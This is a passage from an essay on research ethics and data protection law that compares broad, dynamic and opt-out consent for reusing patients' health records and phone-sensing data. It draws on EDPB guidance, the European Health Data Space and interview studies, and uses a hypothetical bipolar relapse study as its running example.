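Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they object to treating consent and anonymity as the only tests of whether a use of data is acceptable. They recommend following the example of medicine, where a patient who signs a consent form can rely on experts and an ethics board having already judged the study worthwhile and its risks reasonable. This is a good argument for reviewing the purpose as well as asking the patient. But the medical example fits Anna's original study better than the drinking model, which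 could go ahead in the United States without a board's review.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues go further and argue that much research on existing health records should need no consent. They start from a "duty of easy rescue", which holds that people ought to do what greatly benefits someone else when it requires little sacrifice. In Peter Singer's well-known example, a passer-by can save a drowning child by getting muddy. Sharing a record takes no effort, so the main downside for the patient is the risk of a privacy breach. They estimate that healthcare providers' breaches affect about 0.02% of Americans a year, compared with a 0.7% chance of injury on the roads.

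The 0.02% figure leaves out most of the breached records in their data because it excludes companies that manage records for hospitals, on the ground that such companies don't do research. But a phone study may well depend on an outside company for its app or storage. Including all the breaches in the data raises the figure to about 0.33%, roughly fifteen times as high. That is still lower than the risk of a road injury, but it covers only breaches that someone noticed and reported. It does not include cases where a lawful recipient quietly works out whose record is whose.

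Porsdam Mann and colleagues also point out that refusing consent does little to protect a hospital record, because the hospital keeps it anyway. This applies to Anna's admissions but not to her location trace, which the clinic holds only because she joined the study. They accept that mental health research can carry more than minimal risk, and that researchers should then normally ask for consent. They would make an exception if strict security, such as keeping the data inside a locked facility, reduced the risk enough. By their standard, the institute could skip consent for work on a secure platform but not for a file it could copy freely.

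The other main argument against requiring consent is that it makes research less accurate, because people who agree differ from people who don't. When Hamburg's cancer registry had to ask for consent, registrations fell by 70% and research using the registry stopped. De Man and colleagues reviewed fifteen studies of requests to reuse health records. Where patients had to opt in, those who did were more often male, better educated and richer. One Australian study asked some mothers to opt in to linking their children's vaccination and hospital records, and told others they could opt out. Only 21% of the first group opted in, while 96% of the second stayed in. Across all the opt-in studies, however, 84% of people agreed.

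The effect of refusals on a relapse model depends on why people refuse. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 patients to share their phone data, and 200 of them will relapse within a year. If 80% of those who will stay well agree but only 50% of those who will relapse do, the file contains 640 people who stay well and 100 who relapse. The relapse rate in the file is 13.5% instead of 20%, so the model's estimates will be too low. If nothing else affects who refuses, the model can still rank patients correctly, and the hospital can adjust the estimates once it knows the true rate. But if patients who become suspicious before a relapse are especially likely to refuse, and also use their phones differently, the file will contain too few examples of that pattern for the model to learn it.

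Researchers disagree about how serious such bias usually is. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an exchange in which Rothstein and Shoben judged it small and largely correctable. Groenwold and co-authors replied that the same hypothetical study was compatible with much larger errors, and that nobody can measure the true error without data on the people who refused. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* (2022) distinguishes bias from impracticality, since asking may be feasible even if the answers would bias the results. The distinction matters because ethics boards can waive consent if asking is impractical, the risk is minimal and the research has social value, and researchers often cite bias as the reason asking is impractical.

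In *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, Ploug (2020) rejects the argument from easy rescue. He says that Porsdam Mann and colleagues have turned the duty to rescue, which is a duty to prevent harm, into a duty to provide any large benefit that requires little sacrifice. By their definition, a passer-by might have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing. He adds that record research may not prevent harm, because it can fail or never reach patients. He thinks people have a general duty to help others but may choose how. In *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, Müller (2022) also questions whether patients have a duty to share their records for AI.

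Ploug also thinks that Porsdam Mann and colleagues overlook some harms. He cites studies in which 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information from health staff because of privacy concerns. If using records without consent made more patients do so, it would worsen their care and make the records less accurate for research. He adds that research can stigmatise a group even if every record remains secure. For example, a model that links bipolar disorder to heavy drinking could make employers more suspicious of everyone with the diagnosis.

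The risk of stigma is a weaker argument for individual consent than Ploug suggests. If Anna refuses and 149 others agree, the institute can still publish the finding, and it will affect her as much as them. An ethics board could stop the project or require changes on behalf of everyone with the disorder. Ploug replies that a board can't know each person's values. Anna might accept the privacy risk and still refuse to help build a model that could cause someone like her brother to lose his job, and a board would learn of that objection only if somebody asked her.

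## Broad, dynamic and opt-out consent: the rules and what participants say

Consent models differ mainly in when, if ever, someone asks the patient for permission. Under broad consent, Anna agrees once, when she joins, to future projects in a stated area such as bipolar disorder. Under dynamic consent, researchers ask her about each new project, or each stage of one, as it arises. Under an opt-out, nobody asks her, and researchers may use her data unless she has said no.

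Broad consent lets the research institute start a new project without contacting 150 people, but somebody has to judge whether the project fits what they agreed to. Dynamic consent requires the clinic to keep in touch with patients for years and to leave out anyone who doesn't reply. An opt-out keeps nearly everyone in the file, though the data holder has to remove those who have refused. In the United States, the institute could usually avoid choosing among these models by working with coded data, which the research rules don't treat as involving human subjects. This is harder under the GDPR, because a coded location trace is usually still personal data.

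### A new purpose still needs a legal basis

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) give the most detailed account of the EU rules. The EDPB adopted the draft on 15 April, took comments until 25 June and had not published a final version by early December. The law itself may also change. A proposal that the EU institutions have yet to negotiate would define scientific research in the GDPR. Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutions, welcomed it in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November.

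An organisation that wants to use personal data for a new purpose normally has to test whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible, so the clinic could pass Anna's data to the institute without either of them running the test.

Even with the presumption, the institute needs a legal basis for the reuse, such as consent, a public-interest task laid down in law, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the patients' interests. Because these are health data, it needs a further ground, usually explicit consent or a specific EU or national law. If Anna consented only to research on relapse, her consent does not cover the model that estimates heavy drinking. The institute would have to ask her again or find another basis.

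The second option weakens consent considerably. If national law allows health research in the public interest, the institute may be able to train the drinking model without asking Anna. She could object, but the draft lets a data holder reject an objection when the work is necessary for a public-interest task. If the institute relied on her consent instead, she could withdraw it and the institute would have to stop.

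Anna may not know whether she has consented only to take part in the study or also to the processing of her data. The EDPB distinguishes the two. Research ethics requires consent to take part, while consent to data processing is one possible legal basis under the GDPR. A clinic may request both on one form if it keeps them clearly apart. It may also request only consent to take part and rely on a public-interest law for the data. In that case, leaving the study would end the recording but would not by itself remove the legal basis for using what her phone had already sent.

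The presumption applies only to genuine research. The EDPB looks for a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results, independence, a contribution to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to add something new. *Scientific research* (2026), the EDPB's plain-language summary, suggests asking whether a project is "purely an internal data analytics exercise". Commercial research can qualify, but an app company that tunes its relapse alerts and publishes nothing would struggle to show that anyone could verify its results. If the institute later wanted to use the patients' records to set insurance prices, it would still have to run the compatibility test.

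### How wide an area can one signature cover?

Under the draft, researchers asking for consent must name an area, such as cancer medicine, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments from genetic research, rather than "scientific research" in general. Before each project begins, they must check that it falls within the area and that participants would reasonably expect it. If either check fails, they must ask for separate consent.

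Suppose Anna had agreed to "research on bipolar disorder". That consent would cover a second relapse model but not a drinking model meant for the general population. If the form had said "mental health research", the drinking model would fall within the area, and whether her consent covered it would depend on what patients expect. The EDPB recommends consulting groups that represent them. Otherwise the institute, which wants the data, would decide for itself whether its project fits the consent.

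Because the purpose is loosely defined, the EDPB wants other safeguards to compensate. Researchers should publish detailed information about each project as it develops and let participants subscribe to updates, so they can decide whether to withdraw. The EDPB also suggests time limits, access controls, an independent trustee to manage the data, and an oversight body that might include a participants' representative. An existing ethics board can serve as the oversight body if it oversees the data well enough.

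The draft's main example is a network of university hospitals that pools coded treatment records. Patients consent to research in a broad range of named medical disciplines, without limiting it to particular diseases. An independent ethics committee approves every project and provides most of the protection, and the hospitals ask patients again before adding a discipline. This comes close to the general consent that the EDPB rejects, since patients learn little more from a long enough list of disciplines than from the words "medical research".

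The time limit in this example also protects less than the EDPB's summary suggests. The summary describes the consent as valid for five years. In the full text, the hospitals stop adding new records after five years unless the patient agrees again, but they may keep using the old ones for a further fixed period. Stopping new records does little to protect Anna's location trace, because her phone stopped recording after one year, and by the sixth year a stranger could find it easier to link the trace to her name. For passive data, a time limit should also cover storage and use, or at least require the holder to reassess the re-identification risk before continuing.

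Britain has moved in the same direction as the EU draft. According to the ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), updated on 18 November, a 2025 act explains when consent can cover broader areas of related research, if researchers follow the relevant ethical standards.

### Asking again

The EDPB considers dynamic consent often appropriate where researchers have close and lasting contact with participants. The bipolar study is a good candidate because its app is already on the patients' phones and could display a request. Researchers could use it to tell Anna about the drinking model before anyone trained it. They could also tell her that AI agents can now identify the people behind many traces, which the original form could not have included. The draft allows researchers to combine broad consent for projects inside the stated area with a new request for anything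 outside it.

The drawback is that people stop answering. Suppose the clinic sends its 150 patients ten requests over five years, and each time 90% of those still responding agree. If anyone who misses a request never returns, the tenth project has 150 × 0.9^10, or about 52 patients. Of the thirty who were admitted during the study, about ten would remain. If people miss requests at random and come back, every project has about 135 patients, but still only about 52 would be in all ten. The clinic can't count silence as agreement, because consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act. Patients who are becoming depressed may also be more likely to ignore the message, so the clinic could lose the records most needed for a relapse model.

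Dynamic consent also makes de-identification weaker, because somebody has to keep the link between P-0417 and Anna's phone number to ask her again. The clinic or a trustee could hold the key and forward the institute's requests, so that the institute never learns who she is. But whoever holds the key would have to keep it after the study ends, and it can leak for as long as it exists.

Researchers who ask for consent repeatedly also have to allow for illness. The EDPB advises them not to rely on consent from patients whose condition severely affects their capacity to give it. In one of its examples, an institute studying a neurological disease excludes such patients. A relapse study would lose some of its most informative participants if it did the same. For bipolar disorder, the clinic could instead keep each request open for several weeks, so that nobody has to answer during an episode.

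### Opting out of the European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, signed in February 2025, makes secondary use of health data the default. Hospitals, companies and other holders will have to make their health data available for research and certain other purposes. Individual researchers and very small firms won't have to supply data unless national law requires it. An official body in each country will decide who gets access.

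| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation starts to apply, but not most of the rules on secondary use |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use and the opt-out, for hospital records, medical devices, wellness apps and other data |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of behavioural factors that affect health, genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts |
| By 26 March 2033 | The European Commission evaluates the scheme, including the opt-out |

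Sleep data held by a smartwatch maker could therefore enter the system in 2029, and the bipolar study's data could follow in 2031, once its first results had been published. The list of data that holders must supply makes no exception for cohorts whose participants agreed to only one use. But countries may add stricter safeguards for genetic data and for data from wellness apps and biobanks.

Anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision. Once someone opts out, the national body may not release their data under permits it approves later, but permits it has already approved are unaffected. A permit can last ten years, and the body can extend it once for up to ten more. If the body approved a project the day before Anna opted out, researchers could use her data for ten years, and possibly for up to twenty, since the article on opting out does not mention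 extensions.

An opt-out also works only if the holder can find the person's records. A holder that no longer needs to know who people are does not have to keep or acquire information just to honour a refusal. De-identification can therefore block an opt-out even when it is too weak to prevent re-identification. If the clinic had destroyed its key, it could leave Anna's trace in the file because it could no longer tell which one was hers, even though her colleague might still be able to.

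National law may override an opt-out for public bodies working in public health, or for others carrying out public tasks in that field. They must need the data for purposes such as protecting public health or doing research important to the public interest, and must have no other timely and effective way to get the data.

Another limit is that an opt-out applies in the country that provided the care and does not automatically carry over to other countries, according to the non-binding *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026). If Anna lived in Milan and spent a week in an Austrian hospital, she might have to opt out in both countries. Each country may also decide whether to offer finer choices than a single yes or no. BBMRI-ERIC's *Opt-Out from Secondary Use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), which presents the views of patient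 advocates, calls harmonised implementation desirable.

The right to opt out covers only secondary use under this regulation. It would not stop a broker from selling Anna's location or cancel a contract under which the clinic sends files directly to the institute.

The scheme has protections that many consent-based studies lack. Researchers may work on individual records only inside a secure environment, and only if anonymous data would not serve their purpose. The national body must check downloads and release only non-personal data. UK Biobank had its volunteers' consent but no such check when its data leaked. For someone whose main worry is a leak, supervised reuse without consent could be safer than data collected with consent but kept in a file that anyone at the institute can copy.

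### What patients and caregivers say

Interviews give some reason to doubt the European scheme's assumption that people who say nothing are content for strangers to study their data. *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data* (Hurley, 2026) describes interviews with 20 American adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 20 caregivers about data from continuous sensing in mental health care. Most regarded the data as highly sensitive and were reluctant to share them beyond their clinical team. Many trusted existing protections but often misunderstood them or overestimated their strength.

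Before each interview, participants watched a seven-minute video about the technology, which the interviewer paused to check their understanding. The video covered what sensors collect and how clinicians might use the results, so it may not have corrected mistaken beliefs about privacy law. Someone can evidently understand how a phone measures mood and still be wrong about who may sell the data. A consent form for passive sensing should explain the technology and the legal protections separately, for instance by stating that HIPAA might not protect the copy of the data on an app company's server.

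The interviews show what kinds of misunderstanding occur, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, a view held by 15 out of 20 caregivers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 53% to 89%. This sample was not random, because the families came from a study that was testing sensing tools, and 40 of the 63 people contacted agreed to an interview. It left out people who had refused to be sensed, who may well trust the protections less. The earlier study had also recorded its participants in a laboratory, so they gained no experience from it of a phone logging their location for months. The researchers classed each person's views as high, medium or low, which makes the results less precise than ratings by the participants would be.

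Kostick-Quenet (2026), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, reports on a larger group of 102 people.

| Group | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Adolescent patients | 20 |
| Caregivers | 20 |
| Clinicians | 20 |
| Developers of the technology | 21 |
| Scholars of ethics, law, policy or philosophy | 21 |

The 40 adolescents and caregivers appear to be the same people Hurley describes, since the ages, family details, interview dates and research grant all match. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence, and their samples can't be added together.

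Interviewees expressed concerns about privacy and data protection in 88 of the 102 interviews (86%), doubts about whether the technology can be trusted in 71%, and concerns about possible harm to patients in 64%. But the interviewers asked everyone about privacy, and a single relevant remark was enough for a person to count. The 86% therefore means that nearly everyone could name a privacy concern when prompted, not that they would refuse to take part or that privacy matters more to them than better treatment.

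Both papers recommend dynamic consent. Kostick-Quenet would make it part of a "personalized road map", a plan that patient and clinician agree on in advance. It would set out which measurements to monitor, how and when to share feedback, what would trigger clinical action, and what happens when the algorithm's inferences don't match the patient's experience. This would suit Anna, who could decide while well what the clinic should do with data from a manic week. But interviews can't show whether patients would keep such a plan up to date, and Kostick-Quenet acknowledges that dynamic consent remains difficult to put into practice.

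### What experts agree on

*Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* (Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho, 2021) used a modified Delphi process to seek agreement among American experts. In a Delphi process, panellists answer without knowing who else is on the panel, see a summary of the replies and then reconsider, which keeps the most senior person from dominating. The panellists came from computer science, mental health care, law and ethics, and the researchers also sought out people with a mental illness and some experience of advocacy or policy.

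The panellists agreed strongly that privacy, transparency, consent, accountability and fairness need attention. They were especially worried about gaps in existing regulation and about companies selling or analysing personal data outside the health system. However, agreement was strongest on statements broad enough to cover many applications. This limits what the result can settle, since advocates of broad consent and of dynamic consent can both agree that consent matters.

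A Delphi process is also designed to make opinions converge, so its consensus doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed at the start. People with a mental illness who do advocacy work may see consent differently from patients who have never thought about data policy. The panel is better evidence of the problems a consent process has to address than of the process patients would accept.

### What people do when the choice is real

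People can express reluctance in an interview without having to act on it. Real choices also depend on the effort involved and on what happens if a person does nothing. In the Australian study of vaccination records, 21% of the mothers who had to opt in did so, and 96% of those who could opt out stayed in. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 21% of mothers would actively agree, 4% would actively refuse, and the remaining 75% would go along with the default.

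The outcome therefore depended on the default for three mothers in four. The opt-in rate of 21% and the opt-out rate of 4% cover only the mothers who acted, so they don't show how many of the others objected or approved. Vaccination records reveal much less than a year of location data, so both rates might be different in a phone study.

About five weeks after UK Biobank volunteers' data appeared for sale, only 0.04% of the volunteers it could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. This suggests considerable loyalty among people who had volunteered for research years earlier, though some may have seen no point in leaving once copies of their data were outside UK Biobank's control. It is much weaker evidence about patients who were never asked for consent.

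The same difficulty will arise when the European Commission evaluates its opt-out in 2033. If 3% of people have refused by then, the rest may approve, may not care, or may never have heard of the scheme. The Commission can interpret that figure only if it also asks a sample of those who did not refuse whether they knew they could.

A trial is needed to choose between broad and dynamic consent for phone studies. A clinic could randomly assign patients to one or the other and record how many join, how many answer each later request, and how many leave. After six months, it could ask them who holds their location data and whether anyone could trace it to them. Reluctant patients might decline the trial itself, so the clinic would also need at least the ages and diagnoses of those who said no. Researchers can use the interviews and the Delphi panel to help decide what to ask, but not to predict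 how many people would tire of the requests.

### Matching the model to the data

| Strain on consent | Broad consent | Dynamic consent | European opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown future uses | Eased if the area is narrow and someone independent reviews projects | Largely relieved for people who answer | Left to the national body, unless a country offers finer choices |
| Growing risk of re-identification | Left, unless updates mention it | Eased if each request gives the current risk | Left, though the secure environment reduces it |
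| Understanding what one agrees to | Harder, because the description is general | Easier, because each request concerns one project | Not required |
| Missing or unrepresentative patients | Some, at enrolment | Some at enrolment and more at each request | Probably few |
| Withdrawing from a trained model | Left | Left | Left, and existing permits continue |
| Data about relatives and friends | Left | Left | Left |

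No single consent model suits everything the bipolar study does. Broad consent with outside review is reasonable for further research on relapse that stays on a locked platform, because neither the purpose nor the people with access change much. Asking patients for consent again is worth losing some participants when something important changes, such as a project inferring a new kind of fact about them, a company gaining access, or traces leaving the platform. These changes are rarer than new projects, so patients would get fewer messages than under full dynamic consent.

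An opt-out is easier to justify for hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone does research, than for location traces. Most families in Hurley's study were reluctant to have sensing data shared beyond their clinicians. Since the clinic already has to ask permission to record a trace, it can ask about reuse in the same conversation.
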